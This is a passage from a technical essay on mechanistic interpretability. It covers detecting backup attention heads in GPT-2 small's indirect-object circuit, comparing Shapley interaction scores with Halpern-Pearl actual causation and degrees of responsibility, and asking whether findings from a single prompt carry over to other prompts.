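averaged over prompts. Here $p_k$ is the intact model's probability for token $k$. Subtracting the mean $\bar v$ is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. The method doesn't need to know the correct answer, but it also can't tell whether a head has begun to help or to hinder.

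The growth in a head's effect includes interactions of every order between that head and the primaries. Suppose there are two primaries, $p$ and $q$. We can write the joint effect of ablating all three heads as a sum of Möbius coefficients, $I$, one for each subset:

$$z_\varnothing - z_{pqu} = I_p + I_q + I_u + I_{pq} + I_{pu} + I_{qu} + I_{pqu}.$$

Ablating only the primaries gives $I_p + I_q + I_{pq}$. Subtracting this leaves the effect of $u$ once the primaries are gone, which is $I_u + I_{pu} + I_{qu} + I_{pqu}$. In the intact model, the effect of $u$ is just $I_u$. The difference between these two effects is therefore $I_{pu} + I_{qu} + I_{pqu}$, which contains every interaction that links $u$ to the primaries. The same cancellation works for any number of primaries:

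$$(z_P - z_{P \cup u}) - (z_\varnothing - z_u) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq P} I_{R \cup u}.$$

With the three name movers as primaries, the sum has seven terms for each candidate. We can measure their total without calculating each one, so testing all 141 other heads takes only 284 runs per prompt, including the intact run. However, terms with opposite signs can cancel, and the total doesn't show which primary a candidate backs up. It also describes only what happens when all three primaries are removed, whereas a Shapley index averages over many contexts.

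### Does the growth score find the backups?

The experiments tested whether growth ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | Evidence used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
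| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the primaries | Model without primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, pair interactions only | Ablations of single heads and pairs | 0.927 |
| Growth in AtP* | Both models | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect | Both models | 0.941 |
| How closely a head's activity tracks that of the primaries | Intact model | 0.93 |
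| Attention to the correct name | Intact model | 0.96 |

Comparing the two models matters much more than how we measure effects, since AtP* does almost as well as ablation once we take the difference. Higher-order terms also add little here, because pair interactions alone score 0.927.

The paper's main comparison is between 0.941 and 0.665, the best result for a method that estimates each head's effect in the intact model. But in the last two rows, other evidence from the intact model identifies the backups about as well as the method that scored 0.941. This is consistent with the proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look like an irrelevant head, because the real backups were not perfectly dormant and contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed the primaries. Tracking the primaries' activity requires knowing which heads are primary, and the attention test requires knowing what a name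 mover attends to. Neither test shows that a head's effect grows when the primaries fail, but an experimenter could use either one to choose candidates in IOI without the extra ablations.

Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking are documented backups, and only six of the top 20. Four is still far more than the roughly 0.5 expected in the top eight by chance. The other four heads in the top eight may be backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list.

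Wang and colleagues chose the backups by ablating the name movers, so a method that also ablates the name movers might tend to agree with their choice. To avoid this circularity, *Conditional Co-Ablation* identifies a second set of five heads by their attention, their copying behaviour and their small direct contribution in the intact model. Using growth to detect these heads gives a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single-head ablation. Three of the five are documented backups, so the two tests are not fully independent.

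The result depends on removing the right heads. Of 5,000 random sets of three heads, 16 matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so general disruption is not enough to make the backups stand out. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688.

The analyst must therefore already know some of the primary heads. The list need not be complete, since removing just one name mover gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. If two heads are active together and hide each other's effects, ordinary ablation may not identify even the one head needed to begin.

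### Does adding the backups complete the circuit?

The paper's incompleteness score is the difference, in logits, between the effect of removing the name movers from the circuit and from the full model. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth to a circuit without backups lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the documented backups instead lowered it only to 0.30, and adding random heads raised it slightly.

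However, a lower incompleteness score doesn't show that a method has found the right heads. Ranking heads by their effect after removing the primaries, without subtracting their original effect, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, but only one of its top eight heads is a documented backup. The top eight from AtP* lowered it to 0.31 and include no documented backups. Apparently, many sets of heads can make the circuit respond by about the right amount.

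A more specific test compared removing the selected heads with removing the documented backups, with the name movers removed in both cases. The resulting logit differences on individual prompts differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The growth score therefore did better than random selection, but the selected heads are not a close substitute for the documented backups, because removing the name movers and documented backups together lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

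There is better evidence that the selected heads take part in self-repair. After removing the name movers, the experimenters froze these eight heads at their original values so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. But freezing the top eight heads from AtP* lowered it by 1.36. Some of those heads may normally reduce the logit difference and reduce it less after the ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. Self-repair evidently involves more than the eight documented heads.

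The method has less support outside IOI in GPT-2 small. Across 12 experiments involving four kinds of primary heads, growth predicted which heads would carry the repair with an average rank correlation of only 0.12. In eight other models, the experimenters removed induction heads together with the ten heads that growth ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but AtP* had a slightly larger average advantage over random heads (6.9 times, compared with 6.7 for growth). Growth is a promising way to find backups for a group of heads we already understand, but it hasn't proved generally better than estimates made from the intact model.

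### Interactions without interventions

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculates interactions from attention patterns and doesn't ablate anything to do so. The method records which tokens each head attends to most strongly on 500 maths problems, and then measures how varied these records are using entropy, $H$. For heads $i$ and $j$, the interaction is their mutual information:

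$$H_i + H_j - H_{ij}.$$

This measures how well one head's attention predicts the other's. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. It also doesn't involve the model's output. Two heads may attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them, or attend to different tokens and both be necessary for the answer.

There may also have been too few examples to measure redundancy. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, nearly every pair of heads scores 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy possible with 500 examples. A head reaches it if its attention record is different for every example. Two such heads have $H_i = H_j = H_{ij} = \ln 500$, so their mutual information is also $\ln 500$. Even heads that attended to tokens at random would probably get this score if the texts were long enough. The small sample could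 therefore explain the uniform scores, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy.

Bouchaffra's main finding is that every group of three heads tested has a negative interaction, which the paper takes as evidence of higher-order redundancy. This may have the same cause. For three heads, the score is

$$H_{ij} + H_{ik} + H_{jk} - H_i - H_j - H_k - H_{ijk}.$$

If one head has an entropy $h$ below $\ln 500$ and every other entropy equals $\ln 500$, the score is $-h$. In GPT-2's first layer, heads 0, 1 and 2 score −5.403. Head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pair scores are about 5.4, so this score is close to what we would expect even if the heads were unrelated.

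Bouchaffra does intervene in a later test, by removing the heads with the lowest importance scores. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same number at random raised it to about 38. But below about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. The importance score adds a head's own entropy to half the sum of its pair interactions, and near the ceiling those interactions depend mostly on individual heads' entropies. We would need a comparison with entropy alone to know whether the interactions help choose which heads to remove.

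## Can Shapley scores tell a cause from its unused backup?

Shapley scores calculated from ablations cannot tell a cause from its unused backup. The preemption and overdetermination models show why. In both, an upstream head (c) activates the primary head (a = c), and either the primary or a second head (b) is enough for the correct answer (y = a ∨ b). In the preemption model, the second head is a backup that the upstream head activates only if the primary is inactive (b = c ∧ ¬a). In the overdetermination model, the upstream head activates both (b = c). Under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, the primary is a cause by itself in the preemption model, but only part of a joint cause in the overdetermination model.

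### Different models with the same coalition values

To find v(S), we let the heads in S run and set the others to 0:

| Heads running | Preemption: a, b, y | Overdetermination: a, b, y |
|---|---|---|
| Any set without c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| c and a | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| c and b | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both models have the same output y in every row, so they have the same coalition values, v = c ∧ (a ∨ b). They differ only in the value of b when all three heads run, and v doesn't include that value.

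We can write v as the sum ca + cb − cab, so its Möbius coefficients are +1 for {c, a}, +1 for {c, b} and −1 for all three heads. Splitting each coefficient equally among the heads in its set gives Shapley values of ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔ for c and ½ − ⅓ = ⅙ each for a and b. The Shapley interaction index is 1 − ½ = +½ for the pairs ac and bc, and 0 − ½ = −½ for ab. These numbers correctly show that c works with either a or b and that a and b can replace each other, but not whether b did anything in the intact run.

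Changing the index doesn't help, because every index in the library by Muschalik and colleagues depends only on the coalition values and so would give identical results for the two models.

The Shapley value also has to give the primary and the backup equal scores. Its symmetry axiom requires equal credit for equal contributions, and a and b each add 0 to the empty set and 1 to {c}. A rule without this axiom could favour a over b, but if it used only v, it would have to favour a in both models.

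Two real heads that are active together will often have different coalition values from a primary and its backup. If the logit difference were a + b, it would be 2 in the overdetermination model and 1 in the preemption model with all heads running. The interaction between a and b with c running would then be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the first case and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the second. But two active heads would also have an interaction of −1 if later layers limited their joint effect to 1, so a negative interaction can mean that one head responds to the loss of the other, or that both are active and the output has reached a ceiling.

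### The missing measurement

Either of two further measurements tells the small models apart. We can measure b in the intact run, where it is 0 in the preemption model and 1 in the overdetermination model. Or we can ablate a while holding b at its value from the intact run; y is then 0 in the preemption model and still 1 in the overdetermination model.

In the preemption model, the frozen run repeats one we already have, because freezing b at 0 is the same as ablating it and leaves only c running. The new information is that 0 was b's actual value. With real heads, the frozen run will usually be new, because a quiet backup's output rarely equals the zero or average that replaces it in an ablation. The frozen run is also more informative than the head's output alone, since a head may write something to the residual stream that has no effect on the answer. In the IOI experiment by Vaidyanathan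 and colleagues, freezing later heads put the name movers ahead of their backups.

The Halpern-Pearl definition also depends on this information. Suppose a separate head d feeds the backup, so b = d ∧ ¬a, and both a and d are active. If we leave b out of the model, the equation for the answer becomes y = a ∨ (d ∧ ¬a), or equivalently y = a ∨ d. This is overdetermination, so a and d become a joint cause under the 2015 version. This is also why the rock-throwing model has separate variables for the hits. The definition's advantage over a Shapley score therefore depends on including a variable for the backup's output.

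### Shapley values that use causal order

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into Shapley values, mostly to explain a model's predictions in terms of input features such as age or income. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which known causes join before their effects, rather than over every order in which the players could join. In a model that predicted income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and other features that come after it in the causal order.

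This method appears to tell the two models apart on our ablation values, but only because we used their equations to choose the permitted orders. In the preemption model, a influences b, so the only permitted order is c, a, b. Restoring c adds 0, restoring a then adds 1, and restoring b adds 0. In the overdetermination model, a and b can join in either order, so each gets ½. In a real transformer, we know the layers but not these equations. If a is in an earlier layer than b, the order is c, a, b in both models, so a gets all the credit even when b was equally active.

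Frye and colleagues' own coalition value doesn't distinguish the models either. It is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in S. In both models, knowing that c is active is enough to predict the answer, and c comes first, so it gets all the credit.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) reports a further problem with restricting the order. For a network that computes the exclusive or of two inputs, each input has a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. If we add a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½. This matters for attention heads because layer order permits a link from every head to every later head, and many of these links probably have almost no effect. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports that asymmetric values also treat mediation inconsistently when the features are effects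 of the thing predicted, but this doesn't arise for heads, which all come before the output.

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the coalition value instead:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

Causal Shapley values score a set of features S by the average prediction when an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values and the other features respond. In one example, a model predicts bicycle rentals on two days at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. Shapley values that ignore the links between features attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also give credit to the season, which affects the temperature.

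For attention heads, we can denoise sets of heads: start from a run in which c is 0, set the heads in S to their values from the intact run and let the others recompute. In the preemption model, setting either c or a to 1 produces the answer, while setting b to its actual value of 0 adds nothing, so c, a and b score ½, ½ and 0. In the overdetermination model, setting any one of the three to 1 is enough, so each scores ⅓. Causal Shapley values therefore distinguish the two models, because they use the heads' actual values.

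However, they don't always agree with the Halpern-Pearl verdicts. Take the backup fed by a separate head, b = d ∧ ¬a, with a and d both active in the intact run and both 0 in the baseline run. The coalition values are:

| Heads set to their actual values | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| a, with or without the others | 1 |
| d | 1 |
| b | 0 |
| d and b | 0 |

Setting only d to 1 activates the backup, because a is still 0. The resulting scores are ⅚ for a, ⅓ for d and −⅙ for b, so d gets a third of the credit even though it contributed nothing. In the 2015 version, d is not a cause, because its signal went to a head that never became active, and the answer is correct with or without d as long as a has its actual value.

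Urbaniak and colleagues describe a case with the same equations. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her because she is a woman and never looks at her score. They say that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, splits responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. Their own score ranks credit above gender when they freeze no variables, but gender above credit when they average over witness sets.

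Causal Shapley values also change what an interaction means. In the preemption model, c and a have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because setting either to its actual value is enough to produce the behaviour. They look redundant, although a is active only because of c. With ablation, their interaction is +½, which correctly shows that they work together. We would therefore still need the ablation values to tell which heads depend on each other.

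The package *shapr* (2025) calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values for input features, but the user has to supply the causal ordering. An experimenter can intervene on a transformer directly, so the hard part is choosing which runs to compare.

### Degrees of responsibility

A Halpern-Pearl verdict has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't measure how much a head contributed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) if X = x is a cause and 0 otherwise. Here k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values we have to change before the outcome depends on X. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree is 1.

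Degree of responsibility, which builds on the 2001 definition of actual causation, distinguishes the preemption model from the overdetermination model. In the preemption model, we can hold b at its actual value, so k = 0 and the primary's degree is 1, while the backup's is 0. In the overdetermination model, we have to change b from 1 to 0 before a matters, so k = 1 and each head's degree is ½.

Now suppose that five equal heads are active and the model needs at least three of them. To make one head decisive, we have to switch off two of the others, so each head's degree of responsibility is ⅓. The heads' Shapley values must be equal and add up to 1, so each is ⅕. If we vary the number of heads the model needs, only the degree of responsibility changes:

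| Heads needed out of five | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of responsibility can measure fault tolerance. A degree of ⅓ means the answer survives the loss of any two of the five heads, whereas a Shapley value of ⅕ means only that the heads share the credit equally.

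But the degree of responsibility doesn't measure the size of a contribution. In the earlier example of two heads that add 2 and 1 to the logit difference, both are but-for causes of a difference above 3, so each has a degree of 1. Their Shapley values, calculated from the logit difference, are 2 and 1.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) surveys a line of work that grew out of Chockler and Halpern's idea and defines responsibility as a Shapley value. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) first find the smallest groups of agents who could have prevented an outcome by acting differently. They give a coalition the value 1 if it contains such a group and 0 otherwise, and then calculate Shapley values. One advantage over the degree of responsibility is that an agent who belongs to several of these groups gets more credit.

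Their measure of causal responsibility can't distinguish our two models because it uses the but-for test without freezing anything. In both models, the minimal sets of heads whose removal destroys the answer are {c} and {a, b}. The Shapley values are again ⅔ for c and ⅙ each for a and b, so the silent backup gets as much credit as the primary.

Baier and colleagues intend this result. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle and object to freezing Billy's miss, because nobody decided that his rock would miss. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same moment, both of whom we would hold responsible whichever bullet arrived first. The objection is reasonable if the question is whom to blame, but it has little force for attention heads, because they don't make decisions and we want to know which of them produced the answer.

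*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines responsibility as a Shapley value, and lists as one advantage that agents who contribute nothing score zero. Whether a silent backup contributes nothing depends on the coalition values. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is about responsibility in databases, argues that the Shapley axioms don't single out one correct measure of responsibility. The same applies here, because the axioms determine how to divide the credit once we have chosen v, but not whether v should be based on ablated, frozen or denoised heads.

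The results for the two small models are as follows. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, but the other scores are shares of the total credit.

| Score for c, a and b | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value from ablation | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Causal responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Asymmetric, from ablation in layer order | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
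| Asymmetric (Frye and colleagues) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Causal Shapley value (Heskes and colleagues) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

### A procedure for one prompt

Woydt and colleagues distinguish Shapley scores, which measure marginal contributions, from methods that identify the causes of a single event. An experimenter can use both on the same prompt, with interactions to find heads that substitute for each other and freezing to find out which of them did the work:

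1. Choose the heads, the outcome and the contrast value. In the small models, these are c, a and b, the outcome y = 1 and the value 0.
2. Run the model intact and record every head's output.
3. Measure the coalition values and calculate the interactions. Here the −½ for ab identifies a and b as substitutes, and the +½ for ac and bc shows that each works with c.
4. Check which heads are but-for causes. This takes no new runs, because ablating one head is the same as running the coalition of all the others.
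5. Test each remaining head again with its substitutes frozen at their values from the intact run.
6. If the outcome still doesn't change, ablate the substitutes together and look for the smallest set that changes it.

| Intervention | y in preemption | y in overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate c | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate a | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate a, freeze b | 0 | 1 |
| Switch b to its other value, freeze a | 1 | 1 |
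| Ablate a and b | 0 | 0 |
| Causes found | c; a | c; a and b jointly |

In the fourth row, we switch b to its other value because b is already 0 in the preemption model, so ablating it would change nothing. As before, we leave a free when we test c. Only the two rows with a frozen head need runs that are not among the coalition runs.

With more backups, it is better to freeze them all at once. In the earlier case of a primary head with eight silent backups, the interaction index for each pair of the nine heads is only −⅛, because two heads interact only when the other seven are ablated. Ablating just two heads and leaving the rest intact would show no interaction. Freezing all eight backups takes one run, while trying every witness set takes 256. If that run changes the outcome, we can then release the backups one at a time to find which ones we needed to freeze.

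We should compute the interactions and the verdicts with the same contrast value. If we find the substitutes by replacing heads with their averages and then test them with values from another prompt, the two results come from different interventions.

They should also use the same outcome. Take the heads that add 2 and 1 to the logit difference, with 0.5 from the rest of the model. Their interaction is 3.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, so step 3 would not identify them as substitutes. But if the outcome is a logit difference above 1, either head alone is enough, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. We can calculate both versions from the same runs, using the logit difference to measure each head's contribution and the threshold to find candidates for a joint cause.

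For the preemption model, we would report that a = 1 rather than a = 0 caused y = 1 rather than y = 0, with b frozen at 0. For an IOI prompt, we would name the prompt that supplied the contrast value, say that the outcome was "Mary" scoring higher than "John", and list the frozen heads.

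## What does a verdict about one prompt say about the model in general?

The Halpern-Pearl conditions apply to a causal model together with one input, $(M,u)$. If they show that head 9.9 caused the model to rank "Mary" above "John", the verdict covers only that prompt. If we changed a single name, we would have to run the tests again. A critic could object that actual causation is not law-like, because a law lets us predict cases that nobody has examined, and this verdict doesn't let us predict when head 9.9 will be a cause again.

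### Regularity, invariance and the weights

Some philosophers define causation by what happens in general. In the regularity theory, a cause is regularly followed by its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces this theory to David Hume. John Stuart Mill added that the regularities must be laws of nature. On this view, one prompt can't establish that head 9.9 caused anything, because we would first need to know what happens in similar cases.

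J. L. Mackie defended a version that allows several routes to the same effect. In his version, as described in *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect (an INUS condition). For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house without flammable material nearby. The two together can, but so can other combinations, such as a candle and a curtain.

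The preemption and overdetermination models both fit this pattern. In both, running c with either a or b is enough to produce the correct answer, so a belongs to one sufficient set and b to another. These sets show how the model could reach the answer, but not how it did. Likewise, a theory based only on who threw and whether the window broke counts Billy's throw as a cause, even though his rock hit nothing.

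James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that a causal generalisation must stay true under a range of interventions but need not be a universal law. Hooke's law, for example, holds as we stretch a spring by different amounts, but fails once we stretch it so far that it deforms. By this standard, "head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36" is a poor causal generalisation, because ablating the name movers reverses the sign of the head's effect.

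The best reply to the critic is that the verdict rests on fully general structural equations. In Mackie's theory, laws matter because they support claims about what would otherwise have happened. In a transformer, the weights support these claims, because we know them exactly and they apply to every prompt. If two prompts give every component the same values, the verdict must also be the same.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept a condition of this kind in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where they argue that a counterfactual about one forward pass does not carry over to other inputs "without a structural model". They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about attention heads, because we can rerun the same prompt with one head changed, as long as we specify which other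 heads stay frozen. The worry is more serious for claims about concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows which activations correspond to them.

Still, the reply overlooks that a useful law saves us from checking every case. GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters determine whether head 9.9 is a cause on each of the roughly $10^{61}$ possible 13-token prompts, but we can only find out by running the model on them. A short rule, such as "head 9.9 is a cause when the indirect object comes second", would let us skip this step. We can't read such a rule off the weights, and there may not be one.

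### What an average hides

Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.5 over 100 prompts. *Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* points out that the head could contribute moderately on every prompt, or it could determine the answer on 50 prompts and be irrelevant on the other 50. A third possibility is that the head produces the answer on all 100 prompts, but a backup fully replaces it on 50 of them when we ablate it.

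To compare these cases, we assume that the intact logit difference is 3 on every prompt. The effect is the share of that difference that ablating the head removes. The last two columns count the prompts on which the head is a cause by itself under the 2015 version, each for a different outcome.

| Head | Logit difference after ablation | After ablation with backups frozen | Average effect | Cause of a difference above 1 | Cause of a difference above 2 |
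|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.5 on all 100 | 1.5 on all 100 | 0.5 | 0 prompts | 100 prompts |
| Intermittent | 0 on 50, 3 on 50 | 0 on 50, 3 on 50 | 0.5 | 50 prompts | 50 prompts |
| Masked | 0 on 50, 3 on 50 | 0 on all 100 | 0.5 | 100 prompts | 100 prompts |

A list of the 100 separate effects would be enough to tell the steady head from the intermittent one, without a definition of causation. But the intermittent and masked heads have identical lists, so we can only tell them apart by freezing the backups.

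One weakness of verdicts is that they depend on the threshold. The steady head is a cause on no prompts if the threshold is below 1.5 and on all of them if it is above 1.5, although the head behaves the same way in both cases. A count of verdicts is therefore much easier to interpret if the researcher also reports the effect sizes.

Averaging can hide interactions as well. Suppose that two heads are an AND pair on 50 prompts and an OR pair on the other 50:

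| Prompts | Neither head | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with an AND pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 50 with an OR pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are the same as for two independent heads, although the heads interact on every prompt. Removing one head destroys the answer on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest. Interactions also averaged to zero in the any-two-of-three example, but that average was over contexts. Here there is only one context, so we have to calculate the interaction for each prompt. The 2015 verdicts also distinguish the two groups of prompts, because each head is a cause on the AND prompts and only the pair is a cause on the OR prompts.

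### How much circuits vary

Nobody seems to have counted actual causes over a large set of prompts, so the evidence on real models comes from effect sizes and circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of ablating each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. For many connections, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean.

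In the example of 100 prompts, this ratio is 0 for the steady head and 1 for the intermittent one. A ratio of 0.5 could come from a connection that is fully active on 80% of prompts and inactive on the rest, or from one whose effect varies moderately from prompt to prompt. We would need the effects on individual prompts to tell which.

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether circuits change with the data, using three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections.

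Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is odd. One reason may be that a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one task, subject-verb agreement. Some of the instability probably comes from the cut-off for including a connection, since a small change in scores can move borderline connections in or out.

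The choice of method can matter even more. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one way of estimating effects gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.071. The two circuits were small, with nine and six connections, and shared one, so the low overlap is less dramatic than it sounds. Neither reproduced the full model's answer on most prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are.

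*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already raised doubts about the original IOI circuit. The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model, and other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The circuit scored higher when the indirect object came second in the opening clause. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

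Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation in a circuit's scores between single prompts is largely benign, because the scores divide by the size of the full model's effect. If a circuit misses that effect by 0.2, the error is 5% when the effect is 4, but 2,000% when it is 0.01. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst percentage errors tended to occur on prompts where the effect was small, while absolute errors tended to be larger where the effect was large.

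This convincingly explains the extreme scores, but not why different ablation methods disagree. Prompts with small effects would also distort a count of causes. If "Mary" is barely ahead of "John", a slight change is enough to reverse their order, so many heads will be but-for causes. It would be sensible to count such prompts separately.

Differences between prompt templates are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. In one case, they patched a circuit found on another prompt, expecting it to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

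Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and applied the circuit from each variant to the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. Transfer in one direction may mean that one mechanism contains the other or that they partly overlap, so the seven pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

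Rai and colleagues also showed why a good average score doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task but −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to remember which object is in which box. A circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, largely by combining parts of the two separate circuits. Only 2% of its connections were in neither. Circuits from large mixed datasets may therefore look stable even when the mechanism changes from prompt to prompt.

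### Counting causes and predicting them

The simplest way to generalise from verdicts is to count how often each head is a cause, as in the A11 recipe. Under that recipe, a head with a rate above 80% is classed as always operative, and one with a rate of 20–50% as active only in some contexts. "Always" is too strong, since a head with a rate of 81% is not a cause on 19% of the prompts. The planned command uses 40 prompts, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for a head with a true rate of 50%.

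A rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that a head is a cause whenever the indirect object comes second and never when it comes first. Its rate is 50% in a balanced dataset but 90% in one where the indirect object comes second nine times out of ten. If $r(z)$ is the head's rate on prompts of type $z$, its rate on a new set of prompts is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z)\, r(z),$$

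where $P_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the share of new prompts of each type. The formula assumes that $r(z)$ stays the same within each type, and so that the types capture everything that makes a difference to the verdict.

Joshi and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning, which causal theorists call transportability, for deciding when interpretability findings should generalise. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported, including claims that went beyond the prompts tested. They caution that some of this overstatement may reflect the field's conventional vocabulary rather than a mistake about the evidence. To extend a finding to new prompts, a researcher has to say what those prompts have in common with the ones already tested.

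To generalize from one prompt, we need to find features of a prompt that predict the verdict. For GPT-2 small, the order of the names is a good candidate, because Franco and colleagues found that it separates the model's IOI circuits into two groups. But in Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language, often using the same heads but different signals. A rule we learn from one model may therefore fail in another.

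A feature can also predict past verdicts by chance. If a head is a cause on about half of 100 prompts, an irrelevant yes-or-no feature has about a 3% chance of matching at least 60 of the verdicts. If we tried 200 such features, we would expect about six to do this well. We should therefore choose the rule on one set of prompts and measure its accuracy on another.

We could instead group the prompts automatically and then look for the features. Rai and colleagues estimate which connections matter on each prompt and cluster the prompts by these patterns. In all seven cases where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, the method put the two variants in different clusters. The clusters' circuits clearly separated the variants in four of those seven cases, while the circuits of random groups did so in two. For the remaining pairs of variants, clustering was not consistently better than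 random grouping.

The clustering relies on gradient estimates, which may miss a head when backup heads mask its effect. Clustering prompts by their Halpern-Pearl verdicts, as the A11 page also suggests, would avoid this if the tests froze the right backups, but it would take many more runs. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, and Wu and colleagues say there is still no principled way to tell which templates share a circuit. Without such a method, verdicts on the prompts we have tested don't let us predict the mechanism for a new one.

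### Testing a causal abstraction

A more ambitious approach is to propose a small causal model of the whole task and test whether the network behaves like it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind this. Each variable in the small model corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part should have the same result as changing the variable. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction made in advance.

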